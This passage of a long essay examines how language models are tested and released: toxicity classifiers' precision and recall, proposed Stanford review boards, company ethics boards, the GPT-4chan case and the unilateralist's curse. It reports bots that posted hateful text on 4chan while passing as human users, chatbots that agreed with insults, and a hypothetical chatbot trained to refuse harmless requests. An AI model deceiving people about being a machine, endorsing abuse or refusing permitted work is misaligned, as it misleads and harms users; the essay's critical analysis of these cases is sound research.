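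Precision and recall measure these two kinds of error. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are unsafe. Recall is the share of unsafe messages that the tool flags. Dinan and colleagues ran the tools on 500 messages that people had labelled, and their percentages imply that 217 of these were unsafe.

| Tool | Flagged | Rightly flagged | Unsafe but missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
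| Word list | 16 | 15 | 202 | 93.75% | 6.91% |
| Classifier | 152 | 107 | 110 | 70.39% | 49.31% |
| Perspective API | 91 | 75 | 142 | 82.42% | 34.56% |

Missing unsafe replies or flagging safe ones can reverse a release decision. Suppose the team will release its chatbot only if at most 2% of its replies are unsafe. If 10% are unsafe and the word list performs as it did here, the list will flag about 1% of replies, and the chatbot will pass. The classifier wrongly flagged 45 of the 283 safe messages, or about 16%. At that error rate, a chatbot that never said anything unsafe would fail. The team might then train it to avoid subjects such as alcohol, making it refuse harmless requests without making it any safer.

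For teams that want to avoid inappropriate replies, Dinan and colleagues recommend high recall, or using all the tools together. For identifying abusive users, they favour precision, because a false alarm means accusing an innocent user. They also tell teams to read the replies instead of relying on the totals.

The test for the yea-sayer effect worked less well. The researchers sent each chatbot 510 insulting generalisations, such as "Women are foolish", and used three more tools to guess whether it agreed. One tool counted any reply containing a negative as disagreement. It therefore misclassified more than half of DialoGPT's replies, which began "I don't know why you're being downvoted", a phrase presumably learned from Reddit, and went on to agree with the insult. Small changes in wording also changed the answers. The larger BlenderBot replied "I know, right?" to "Women are usually foolish",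 but when told that women are foolish, it said that men could be just as foolish.

Three of the researchers then labelled 75 replies by hand. They mostly agreed on which replies affirmed the insult, but all three decided this was a poor measure of whether a reply was appropriate. For instance, "I'm not sure what you mean by that" doesn't affirm anything but is a weak answer to a racist remark.

Dinan and colleagues had no automatic test for dangerous advice, the kind of harm most likely to kill someone. They knew of no open-source tool that could recognise a medical question, a threat of self-harm or an emergency in a conversation with a chatbot. They recommended building one and having the chatbot respond with a fixed message written by experts.

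### Measuring toxicity in 2025 and 2026

Automatic toxicity scores become less informative as chatbots improve. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) applied strong measures against toxicity to a DeepMind model and asked people to check the output that the Perspective API still rated as very likely toxic. They judged most of it harmless. With the strictest filtering of the training data, 30.2% of the texts that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". The filtering also made the model worse at handling text by and about marginalised groups, an effect that the toxicity score did not measure.

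Researchers kept using the Perspective API anyway. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, a replication study from May 2026, used it to score text from GPT-2. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs the API, is closing it on 31 December 2026.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service and concluded that it had never been fit for such a central role. Jigsaw retrained the underlying model without giving researchers version numbers. When researchers rescored the RealToxicityPrompts collection with a later version, the number of prompts that counted as toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models in a widely used benchmark. An unchanged model could therefore have failed a developer's fixed toxicity limit under one version and passed it under a later one. Some developers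 also used the service both to filter training data and to grade the resulting models, so the grading could not reveal the filter's errors.

The replacements solve some of these problems. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open-weight models that check text against a written policy, so a developer can keep a fixed copy and state what it means by harmful. But whoever writes the policy decides what counts as harmful. OpenAI offers a free moderation service with 13 categories, but the company can change the underlying model, much as Jigsaw did. Hartmann and colleagues found no available classifier with both a fixed, citable version and clear documentation of what it measures and where it stops working. They recommend human labels where possible, and otherwise open-weight classifiers whose scores researchers have validated. Researchers who use a language model as the judge should publish its instructions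 and settings.

Others have tried to improve the labels. In older collections of test messages, each message usually has one label, even if it is harmful in several ways. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Model*, had ten people check each of 15,063 test items against 15 categories, and kept the labels that a majority chose. For example, a message from someone who wants to hurt a neighbour without getting caught is hateful, threatens physical harm and involves deception. Having several labels helps a developer see which kinds of harm a tool misses. It helps less when people disagree about what is offensive, because a majority vote discards the minority's view, and the minority may be the people the message insults.

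### The missing rule

Dinan and colleagues say their framework is not prescriptive and should not block beneficial research "except in extreme circumstances", which they don't define. In practice, this makes release the default. Two teams with the same model and the same test results could both follow all eight parts of the framework, and one could publish its weights while the other kept them private.

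The lack of a universal limit can reasonably be defended, because people disagree about values and their values change. The tests were also too poor to support one, since GPT-2's score on safe messages was 0% or 12.78% depending on the tool. A pass mark based on such figures would have given researchers false confidence.

But this defence doesn't explain why each team couldn't set its own limit. Before testing, a team could commit in writing to publishing the weights only if human raters find at most one unsafe reply in 100 ordinary ones and none that encourages self-harm, and otherwise to opening only the demo. Another team could choose different figures, and its results could still stop it from publishing the weights. The framework doesn't require teams to set any such limit.

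The 2022 version comes slightly closer to a calculation. If a chatbot avoids medical questions, Bergman and colleagues suggest that the team consider the harm from dangerous questions it fails to avoid, the downside of refusing safe ones, and the loss of useful general advice like that on public health websites. They do not say how to weigh these against each other.

In both versions, the developers also decide whether to release their own model, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, and they are usually the people who most want to publish.

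## Proposals for a review board, 2021 to 2023

Dinan and colleagues left each team to judge its own chatbot. Between 2021 and 2023, several groups of researchers, most of them at Stanford University, proposed using a review board to bring outsiders into such decisions. They borrowed the idea from medicine, where a scientist must get a committee's approval before experimenting on people.

### What a university ethics committee covers

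American universities call this committee an institutional review board, or IRB. Researchers tell it what participants will go through, what they will see and how they will give consent. They cannot start collecting data until the committee approves, and they must return to it if they change the design. It usually approves a plan or returns it with comments, and rarely rejects one. The system developed in response to abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which US health officials left Black men untreated to observe the disease.

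An IRB protects the people in a study. Training a language model on web text may involve no human subjects, which leaves the IRB nothing to review. Even when there are subjects, under US federal rules the IRB is not supposed to consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Suppose a team asks 50 volunteers to rate insults written by its model. The IRB would check that the volunteers had consented and that reading the insults wouldn't distress them too much. It would not consider the harm done if a stranger later used the published model to send such insults to a million people.

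The rule is meant to stop speculation about distant harms from blocking useful research. It may also stop a committee from accepting injuries to participants because the promised benefit to society is large. Rothstein, Zimmerer and colleagues compared ethics review of biomedical research in 22 countries in *International scope of biomedical research ethics review* (2024). Eight countries require ethics committees to consider effects on society, 13 allow it, and only the United States forbids it. In most of these countries, it is unclear how often committees consider such effects or whether doing so changes the research. The US rules apply only to federally funded research and to studies supporting an application to the Food and Drug Administration, so they would not normally cover a company launching a chatbot.

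### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Michael Bernstein, a Stanford computer scientist, got the idea for a different kind of review from an email about a rejected grant application. In it, the philosopher Debra Satz remarked that IRBs looked at risks to human subjects rather than to human society, as Bernstein recalled in the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A*. Bernstein, Satz and their colleagues set up the Ethics and Society Review in 2020. They had no legal power over anyone's research, so they arranged for the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which funds AI research at the university, to withhold each grant until the researchers had completed the review.

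Applicants wrote a page or more about the risks their project posed to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They also had to explain how their design would reduce those risks. The organisers added this requirement after early applicants named a risk and spent the rest of the statement arguing that it was unlikely.

HAI first chose the proposals it wanted to fund. At least two panel members then read each proposal, usually one from a related field and one from a more distant field, and scored their concern from 1 to 5. The panel met to discuss the most worrying proposals and asked some applicants to respond. The panel could recommend against a grant, but HAI made the final decision.

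One team wanted to build a sensor that detects stress at work. It recognised that an oppressive employer could use the sensor for surveillance, but offered little more than a promise to take privacy seriously. The panel asked for specific design features. The team explained how it would protect its data, but not what would happen once a company was selling the sensor. The panel approved the proposal after the team promised to describe the privacy protections, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. This safeguard is fairly weak, because an employer can buy the sensor without reading the papers.

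Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) reported in *ESR* on the panel's first year, when it reviewed six large proposals and 35 small ones. The panel asked all six large teams and ten of the small ones to respond, three of them more than once, and eventually supported all 41 proposals. On 26 of the 35 small proposals, panel members raised a risk that the applicants had left out.

Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the review again, although 37% of those whose proposals had passed the first time would do so only if required. The review had influenced the design of their project, according to 58% of respondents. The sample was small, and the published version of the study, by Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for this figure. If the review had no influence on the 12 projects that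 didn't answer, the share across all 35 would be below 40%.

The interviews suggest a more modest effect. Four of the 16 researchers interviewed could name something concrete they had changed, including an engineer whose team was considering rebuilding its whole research question around privacy. Nobody had measured the researchers' habits beforehand, and a few of them had applied to the programme because it included an ethics review. The pilot is decent evidence that busy academics will tolerate an ethics review and that a panel will notice risks they missed. The study did not measure whether the finished projects did less harm.

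One medical researcher complained that the panel hadn't helped with deciding "whether the positives outweigh the negatives". Release decisions depend on this judgement, but the pilot's only method for making it was discussion. The panel has since become a little more explicit. Stanford HAI (2024) told the National Science Foundation that when safeguards are too weak for the risk, the panel explains to the team why it thinks the benefits don't outweigh the harms, then informs the funder. By then the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, covering over $67 million in research funds.

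If a panel reviews a project before it starts, the team can still change its training data or drop a dangerous feature. But the panel cannot know how the finished model will behave, so its approval is poor evidence that the model is safe to release two years later.

### A neutral board to choose the first users

Two other Stanford proposals dealt with existing models. The earlier one is a few sentences in a long report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), by Bommasani, Hudson and more than 100 colleagues. Foundation models, such as GPT-3, are large models trained on broad data, and people can adapt them to many uses.

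Bommasani and colleagues supported staged release but didn't want developers to choose who got early access. A developer could favour friendly researchers, and even honest researchers might soften their criticism for fear of losing access. The report suggested that a neutral "staged release board", or federal auditors, should choose instead and admit people from many disciplines and parts of society.

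In 2019 a board like this would have picked the outside groups that studied the larger versions of GPT-2. It might have given the weights to Rowan Zellers's team, which studied fake news. OpenAI would still have set the date of each stage of the release and decided what the findings meant.

In the report, Bommasani and colleagues also said they believed that the benefits of release outweighed the harm, mainly because a few well-funded teams could never think of all the good uses or all the tests that outsiders would. They argued that withholding a model would do little to stop sophisticated disinformation campaigns, since anyone able to run one could probably build a similar model. The harm they weighed against the benefits was therefore the spam, abuse, fake reviews and cheating by people who could use a model but not build one.

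This argument about marginal risk is reasonable, but the report did not quantify either side of it. The report also assumed that a group able to build a model would gain little from being given one. A free model saves money, and it may be better than the group's own, as GPT-2 was better than Connor Leahy's copy.

### The Foundation Models Review Board

In May 2022 Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani, Kathleen Creel and Rob Reich proposed a standing review board in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* and described how it would work. Developers' release policies then differed widely. Meta and the BigScience project favoured broadly open release, OpenAI offered the public access through an API, and Google and DeepMind had published only papers about their largest models. Liang and colleagues thought it was a mistake for each developer to set its policy alone, because one careless company could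 do serious damage and companies that didn't share what they learned would each have to discover the same harms.

They broke the decision into four questions:

- What to release: a developer can run tests on a researcher's behalf, offer an API or hand over the weights. It can also provide the means to build a similar model, such as a detailed paper, code, training data or computing time.
- To whom: trusted colleagues come first, then people who apply, then the general public.
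- When: access widens only once the model has met certain conditions, such as passing a safety standard and allowing enough time for study.
- How: the developer keeps looking after the model, lets users report faults publicly, and warns them when it changes or withdraws anything.

The board would deal with the people who apply. Its procedure had five steps:

1. A developer announces which models are available and which research it considers most important.
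2. A researcher submits two or three pages on the aims of the project, the access it needs and how to manage its ethical and security risks.
3. At least three board members, including the developer, review the proposal on its scientific merit, its importance and its ethics statement. They can question the researcher, and the board's chairs then recommend approving, rejecting or deferring it.
4. The developer makes the final decision.
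5. If the answer is yes, the developer provides the access.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how easily someone could fine-tune a model to write propaganda against a religious minority. An ordinary API would only let the researcher measure what the model writes now. A reviewer might suggest that the developer host a copy that the researcher can fine-tune but not download. The study could then go ahead, and the developer could still cut off access. Liang and colleagues hoped that norms would emerge from many specific decisions of this kind, a bit like case law.

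The board would not have reviewed public launches, such as OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT six months after the proposal. Liang and colleagues used "release" to mean access for outside researchers, and explicitly excluded products and trials with ordinary users. The board would have weighed a much narrower set of harms than those of a public launch, mostly that a researcher might misuse the model or let it leak.

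If a developer rejected the board's advice, the wider community would find out. Liang and colleagues favoured openness unless there was a compelling reason for secrecy, but they let the board decide whether to publish proposals and reviews. If it published neither, outsiders would know that a company had turned down an approved project but could not tell whether the company had a good reason.

They wanted the board to include people who understood the technology and people who understood its social effects, drawn from universities, industry and civil society and from a range of demographic groups. They wrote that a board dominated by developers would not deserve public trust, but that one without any developers might achieve little and lose touch with reality. They did not specify the number of seats or who would fill them.

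### Inside or outside the company?

In *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), Schuett, Reuel and Carlier worked through many of the choices that Liang and colleagues had left open. They had in mind a board attached to an AI company that could review launches as well as research access, and might have the power to veto or delay them.

A board's power to bind the company depends largely on whether it is internal or external. An external board is a separate legal body whose contract with the company can make its decisions binding. Even then, the board cannot physically stop a launch. A company that ignores it faces, at worst, legal liability for breach of contract, and a rich company may be willing to pay the damages. An internal board consists of employees, who can more easily learn what is going on in the company, but management can disband it, and its members may damage their careers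 by objecting. An internal board can still be useful. DeepMind's internal committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes.

In 2023 Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which can overturn decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. It had 22 members and a budget of $20 million a year. Meta funded the board several years in advance through a trust, which makes it harder for Meta to punish the board for an unwelcome ruling. But the board's binding decisions were about posts, which are much easier to restore or take down than published model weights.

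Disputes over appointments can end a board before it starts work. Google announced an eight-member advisory council in 2019 and closed it a week later, after staff protested against two members. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a company use a special committee to choose the first members and then let the board choose their successors.

The company also controls most of what an external board sees. It may leave out awkward results or bury them in a long document that arrives late. Board members can look for other sources, but managers tend to be too positive and whistleblowers may be too negative. Schuett and colleagues expect internal auditors and outside assurance firms to provide the most objective information, and recommend checking several sources against each other.

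A board's voting rules can affect whether a model is released. If a board of 20 can act only with the votes of two-thirds of all its members, it needs 14 votes, so it can do nothing when only 12 members attend, even if they all agree. Low attendance then blocks the launch if the company needs the board's approval, but allows it if the company can launch unless the board objects.

| Board | What it considers | Who has the last word | What gives it influence |
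|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and Society Review | Research proposals at a university | The funder | The grant waits for the review |
| Staged release board | Who gets early access to a model | The board on access, the developer on wider release | Not specified |
| Foundation Models Review Board | Researchers' requests for access | The developer | Publicity when a developer rejects its advice |
| Company ethics board | Whatever the company assigns, possibly launches | Depends on the contract | The contract, publicity or resignations |

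### Would a board have worked?

A review board could cause delays. David Magnus, one of the founders of the Stanford review, said that handling 35 or 40 proposals was different from handling 400 or 4,000. Bernstein and colleagues thought that staff or junior scholars could sort the proposals first, which might halve the number that professors had to read. Liang and colleagues kept applications short to limit delays. But under their plan, a slow board would hold up only the outside researchers. The developer could go on selling the model, so customers would be using it before its critics had examined it. A board that reviewed launches could work to a deadline, although a company that wanted a light review could send its documents late.

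Boards can also lack expertise. The Stanford panel once asked a team studying sea levels how it would share its findings with nearby Indigenous communities. The researchers replied that living near an ice sheet doesn't make a community's sea level change more, and the panel accepted the correction. One of the researchers said that having to fill in a form instead of talking to the panel would have been much worse. The panel drew on nine fields, from computer science to anthropology, but all its members were academics. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledged the lack of community members as a limitation. This would be a serious gap in a board reviewing a model that writes abuse, since the people targeted by the abuse may recognise threats that academics miss. No one had tested whether two panels would raise the same concerns about the same proposal.

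Liang and colleagues' board looks especially open to capture by developers. The developer would write the call for proposals, sit among the reviewers and make the decision. It could avoid embarrassing research on hate speech by never inviting any. Liang and colleagues' main reply was that outside reviewers would sometimes bring up information that changed the developer's mind, and that publicity would discourage it from ignoring them. This seems plausible when a developer is unsure, but less so when it has already promised a product to investors. In 2022 the weapons maker Axon announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without first consulting its 11-member ethics board. Nine members resigned and made their objection very public, but only after the announcement.

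The hardest problem is that some developers would never bring their models to the board. Every applicant to HAI completed the Stanford review because they wanted the grant. Liang and colleagues could offer developers only advice, help from outside researchers and someone to share the responsibility with, which would appeal mostly to those who were already cautious. A developer who publishes a model's weights for everyone doesn't need a board to choose which researchers get access. Within weeks of the proposal, one developer published the weights of GPT-4chan, a model trained on hateful posts, and other researchers could only condemn the release afterwards in a public statement.

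Academic conferences also have some leverage. In 2021 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted several papers only on condition that the researchers dealt with ethical problems, and rejected one on ethical grounds, according to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026). But conference reviewers see the work when it is nearly finished, and a company can release a model without submitting a paper. Bernstein and colleagues suggested that companies copy the Stanford method internally, by making new staff positions conditional on a review. This could work quite well in a company whose managers want it to, but it wouldn't restrain the managers themselves.

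### What had come of it by 2026

The Foundation Models Review Board appears never to have started work. After making the proposal, Liang's centre at Stanford concentrated on benchmarks, or standard tests for comparing models, according to Stanford HAI's *Percy Liang on the Center for Research on Foundation Models*. The centre later created a board whose members included the economist Daron Acemoglu, but that board doesn't review releases. Stanford HAI said its job was to advise on an index of how much developers disclose.

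In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), seven developers disclosed the stages their models go through before general release. These can include internal use, tests by trusted outsiders, and A/B tests, in which some users get the new version while the rest keep the old one. No company published detailed figures on how much people used its main model. Without those figures, a release board could not estimate how many people a model's failures reach, even if it knew how often the model fails a test.

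The Ethics and Society Review still operates and still reviews research plans. The Stanford Daily reported that the review also took requests from researchers who were not required to use it and began to expand beyond AI grants.

Some companies have set up their own advisory bodies. Google DeepMind has an internal council that recommends whether to go ahead with a model, and OpenAI has a council of outside experts on users' well-being. Neither is the neutral board that the Stanford researchers wanted, because each company decides what to do with the advice.

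Interest in more independent oversight revived in 2026. That September, *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that AI companies had privately discussed creating a new safety body. The same month, Nossel (2026) drew on experience as a member of Meta's Oversight Board to set out, in *Tying Tech to the Mast*, what effective AI oversight would require.

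Stan (2026) reported on 6 December, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Because the companies will hire the auditors, an auditor may have reason to soften its findings to keep the contract, just as a researcher may to keep early access.

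## GPT-4chan: a model trained on hateful posts, 2022

Boards and auditors can review a language model only if its developer lets them. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, published GPT-4chan, which he called "the most horrible model on the internet". Vee notes in *Automated Trolling* (2022) that Kilcher built it outside any institution, so no ethics committee reviewed it.

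Kilcher trained the model, let it post among people who didn't know it was a machine, and published its weights. In the argument that followed, people often treated these three decisions as one, though several of his critics had no objection to the training.

### Training the model

Kilcher started with GPT-J, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. He fine-tuned it on a public collection of posts from /pol/, the "Politically Incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan. The collection holds about 134.5 million posts in 3.3 million threads. Antonis Papasavva and colleagues published it with *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (2020). They ran the posts through the Perspective API, and 37% received a toxicity score above 0.5.

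Researchers can have good reasons to train a model on hateful posts, such as producing examples for a hate-speech filter. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a medical AI safety researcher and one of Kilcher's main critics, wrote that there was "nothing wrong" with making a 4chan-based model and testing it.

### Posting without disclosure

Kilcher then connected the model to bots that posted on /pol/ as if they were ordinary users. Nine of them made about 15,000 posts in 24 hours, more than 10% of the board's posts that day, according to Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022). A second run brought the total to about 30,000.

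Users noticed that someone apparently in the Seychelles was posting everywhere, and argued over whether it was a government agent or a team. *'This breaches every principle of human research ethics'* (Mellor, 2022) reports that empty posts revealed the bots. People on /pol/ sometimes post a picture without any words, and the model had learned to leave out the words but couldn't add a picture. After Kilcher removed the bots, users kept accusing each other of being bots.

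It is unclear how many of the posts were abusive. Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student at the University of Vermont, gave the model four harmless tweets to respond to, and three of its responses were offensive. She guessed that perhaps 20,000 of the 30,000 posts were toxic, but a sample of four is consistent with any rate from about 19% to 99%. If the bots' posts scored as toxic at the same rate as the posts they were trained on, the figure would be about 11,000. Kilcher said his bots were among the mildest posters on the board.

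He also told Vice that nobody on 4chan was "even a bit hurt by this", because the board was already so toxic. This argument has some merit. If the bots were no worse than the regular users, someone who read 100 posts that day saw about as much abuse as usual, though someone who read the whole board saw at least 11% more. But Kilcher didn't measure the effect on readers, many of whom Oakden-Rayner believed were teenagers at risk of radicalisation. He also didn't address the objection that he deceived people and experimented on them without their consent.

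A university ethics committee would normally have had to review this part of the project. Kilcher replied that he was a YouTuber, not an academic, and that the project was a prank. That explains why no committee had authority over him, but it made no difference to the people reading the posts.

### Publishing the weights

On 3 June Kilcher released a website where anyone could try the model, code for running it on a server, and a video about the project. He also uploaded the weights to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He withheld the code for the bots, which he told The Verge was "engineering-wise the hard part" (*YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan's pile o' bile*, 2022). In the model card, he warned that the model was very likely to produce hate speech and strongly recommended against deploying it without strict limits, but anyone who had the weights could ignore this advice.

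Kilcher challenged Oakden-Rayner to name a concrete harm that people couldn't already cause with GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words. This is a fair question about marginal risk. Andrey Kurenkov, a computer scientist writing in The Gradient (2022), answered that GPT-4chan came ready to produce racist and antisemitic text, which would save work for someone who could program but knew little about AI. Kilcher thought the model was too erratic for targeted hate campaigns. Even if he was right, an erratic model would be enough for someone who only wanted to flood a forum with abuse.

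| Decision | Main objection | Who could stop it | What Kilcher could undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model | Few people objected | Nobody outside the project | Everything, by deleting the model |
| Let it post on /pol/ | It deceived people without their consent | 4chan, which did block him | Future posts only |
| Publish the weights | Anyone could reuse them | Hugging Face, for its own copy | Nothing, once others had copies |

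### How Hugging Face became the reviewer

Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face a few weeks before the release. The company didn't ask him to wait, and an employee later wrote that it should have.

Three days after the model appeared, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, joined *Decision to Post*, a discussion that KCramer had opened on the model's page. Delangue called the 4chan experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but said the model could stay if Kilcher clearly warned people about its problems and the widget that let visitors try it in their browser was off. He thought researchers could learn how a model trained on such data compared with others, and could use it to study parts of the web that already end up in training data.

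The condition that the widget be switched off seems backwards to me, because the widget was the only form of access that Hugging Face could monitor and withdraw, while a download was permanent. Switching it off kept out casual visitors, but as one user in the discussion pointed out, the greater danger was that someone with a copy could generate and spread messages automatically.

Hugging Face's engineers then quickly released a feature for restricting access to a model, and soon afterwards the company blocked all downloads. A staff member explained that the company had three priorities: open research, preventing the spread of content that hurts people, and working with the developer. It tried working with the developer first, but ran out of time and decided that preventing the spread of hurtful content outweighed open research. The company made this risk-benefit judgement without estimating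 either the risks or the benefits.

Kilcher, posting as ykilcher in *Conditions for availability*, asked what he could do to get the model restored. He would accept any warnings or registration the company wanted, but was equally willing for the model to stay down. Oakden-Rayner had already suggested basing registration on the process for accessing certain medical datasets. Researchers must describe their project and sign an agreement, and one dataset also requires them to pass a research ethics course.

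Hugging Face considered restricting the model to researchers but could find no licence or form of access that would ensure people used it only for research, so it blocked the model indefinitely. That standard is very demanding, and the medical registries don't meet it either, though they make applicants identifiable and give them something to lose. With similar controls on GPT-4chan, a single dishonest applicant could still have leaked the weights, and someone at Hugging Face, a small company with no review process, would have had to read the applications.

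By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and copies were available through the Internet Archive. Kilcher asked whether his Hugging Face page could link to another source. The staff said no, but let him keep a link to his own website, even if that site explained how to get the model. The block stopped Hugging Face from distributing GPT-4chan and made the model harder to find by accident, but did little to stop anyone determined to get it.

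Hugging Face had no policy for a case like this. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) traces how it developed one. Its 2021 terms of service let it remove anything it had "a concern" about. A policy from August 2022 set rules for comments, but only invited public discussion of models and datasets. In June 2023 the company introduced a single list of restricted content for comments, models and datasets, which included content that promotes hate speech. Staff would also consider where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it. Staff would still have had to use their judgement on GPT-4chan under those rules, because people could use it to harass others or to build a filter.

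Oakden-Rayner called Hugging Face a "model custodian" and wanted it to run an ethics review. A hosting platform is in some ways well placed to do this, because thousands of small developers who would never apply to a review board use the same few sites. But the platform also responds to complaints from anyone. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that apparently let users make the Chinese leader Xi Jinping sing, citing the licence of the underlying software. It published a redacted copy of the takedown request, and Gorwa and Veale couldn't tell whether a government, a rights holder or someone else had sent it. I think a platform with this much power should publish its reasons and let developers appeal.

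### The statement against Kilcher

On 21 June Percy Liang and Rob Reich, who had helped propose a review board for such models weeks earlier, circulated a statement condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan. By 5 July, 360 people had signed it. Liang and Reich accepted that there could be a reasonable case for training a model on toxic speech, for example to detect it. Their main objection was that Kilcher had deceptively posted tens of thousands of hateful comments, and they wrote much less about the weights.

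Dustin Tran, a senior research scientist at Google Brain, also opposed the model's unrestricted deployment. But he thought a mass letter against one independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour", as Analytics India Magazine reported in *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*. The letter could not undo the release of the weights, and Hugging Face had already blocked its copy, so the letter's most likely use was to discourage the next person from a similar release. Vee doubts that the signatories could speak for an "AI community", since they were a few hundred researchers with credentials addressing thousands or perhaps millions of hobbyists. An anonymous hobbyist probably has much less reason than an established academic to care what 360 researchers think.

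Kilcher defended the project partly by saying it had started a public debate about machines posting among people. It did start one, but Oakden-Rayner received transphobic and other hateful messages after criticising him. Kilcher condemned those messages.

Kilcher's other main defence was that nobody had shown any harm. Os Keyes, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, replied that the harm was so foreseeable that nobody should have to wait for it. I mostly agree with Keyes about releasing the weights. The model had been public for only a few days, and a victim of anonymous abuse would have no way to tell which model had written it. Kilcher's critics were relying on a prediction, but so is anyone deciding whether to publish something that can't be recalled. Kilcher told The Verge that if he had to criticise anything, it would mostly be the decision to start the project.

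### What the truthfulness score measured

Kilcher claimed that the model did better than GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions. In his video, he said that fine-tuning on 4chan "officially, definitively, and measurably" made a model more truthful.

TruthfulQA tests models on questions that people commonly get wrong. In the multiple-choice version, the models of the time scored below chance because they had learned popular misconceptions from the web. GPT-4chan also scored below chance, but by a slightly smaller margin. Kurenkov thinks the most likely explanation is that fine-tuning removed some of these misconceptions and made the model's answers more random.

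For example, suppose each question has one true answer and three false ones, one of which is a popular myth. Random guessing scores 25%. A model that picks the myth 40% of the time and splits the rest evenly among the other three answers scores 20%. If half its answers become random guesses, its score rises to 22.5% without the model having learned anything.

GPT-4chan also did better on the version of the test in which models write their own answers. That version counts an answer as truthful if it states nothing false, so an irrelevant reply can pass. A version of GPT-3 graded the answers, and it may have been less accurate on text in the style of 4chan.

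The result is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4chan was truthful and instead suggests a problem with the test. Vee considers exposing this problem a legitimate contribution to research. Kilcher similarly told Vice that some results had exposed weaknesses in current tests, and that he had posted the model so others could reproduce those results.

I don't think that required public weights. Kilcher could have published the model's answers to all 817 questions, or sent the weights to researchers who emailed him, as he offered to do with his logs of the bots' conversations. Many researchers did ask to run tests on the model, and answering them one by one would have taken time. Kurenkov lists four earlier projects that trained models to generate hate speech for research on detecting it, and none of them released such a model.

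GPT-J and the 4chan posts were already public, so a sceptical researcher could have repeated the training. The release therefore mostly saved work for both researchers and trolls, which limits its benefit as well as its harm. But researchers could have had nearly all of that benefit without trolls getting the model.

### The unilateralist's curse

Because the ingredients were public, many people could have made and released something like GPT-4chan, and only one of them had to do it. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) analyses situations like this, in which several actors can each do something that affects everyone, and each goes ahead if their own estimate of its value is positive. Some estimates will be too high and others too low. If any one actor is enough, the action happens whenever the most optimistic actor favours it, even if everyone else correctly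 thinks it is a mistake.

Suppose a release would do more harm than good, and each of N independent actors has a probability p of wrongly thinking otherwise. The chance that at least one of them releases is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten actors each have a 5% chance of wrongly releasing, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one releases is about 40%. With 50 actors it is about 92%. To bring the risk for ten actors down to 5%, each would have to be wrong only about 0.5% of the time.

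This calculation assumes that the actors err independently. If they read the same papers and tend to make the same mistakes, the risk is lower, and if they always made the same mistake together, it would stay at 5%. The original model also assumes that everyone is trying to do good, which doesn't fit a self-described prank well. But the arithmetic doesn't depend on motives, so the 5% can include people who release a model for attention. Nobody knows the real values of p and N for GPT-4chan.

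The same problem affects hosting, because a block works only if every host refuses. Hugging Face blocked the model, but people got it from the Internet Archive.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that actors share their evidence first, or leave the decision to a group or an institution. If the ten actors in the example voted, and release needed a majority, at least six would have to be wrong at once. The chance of that is about three in a million if their errors are independent, though in practice they wouldn't be.

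If an actor can't consult others but thinks a release is a good idea and sees that nobody else has done it, they should ask whether the others noticed something. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* considers 15 actors whose first impressions are right 75% of the time, when a mistaken release is as bad as a missed opportunity. It finds that those who think the release is good should go ahead with a probability of only about 15%. I doubt many people would decide by lottery, but the advice to be more cautious when many others could act seems sound.

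A serious objection is that people who act without permission also do a lot of good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support conformity. The objection is weaker for irreversible acts such as publishing a model's weights. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

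Other developers have since made 4chan models. frzr-labs remade GPT-4chan as *Yotsuba*, hosted on Hugging Face, and grants access case by case, only to researchers and safety teams whose credentials it can verify. Another developer announced two models in *GPT4chan Series Release*, trained mostly on posts from 2023 and none from /pol/. One reason the developer gave for making them was that it's fun to talk to an imitation of 4chan.

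## Open-weight models and the test of added risk

Yannic Kilcher could make GPT-4chan cheaply because the research group EleutherAI had already published the weights of GPT-J. One of EleutherAI's founders, Connor Leahy, had decided against publishing a copy of GPT-2 in 2019. While building a larger model similar to GPT-3, EleutherAI explained in a blog post why it was now "quite certain" that publishing such a model would do more good than harm.

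### EleutherAI's case for release

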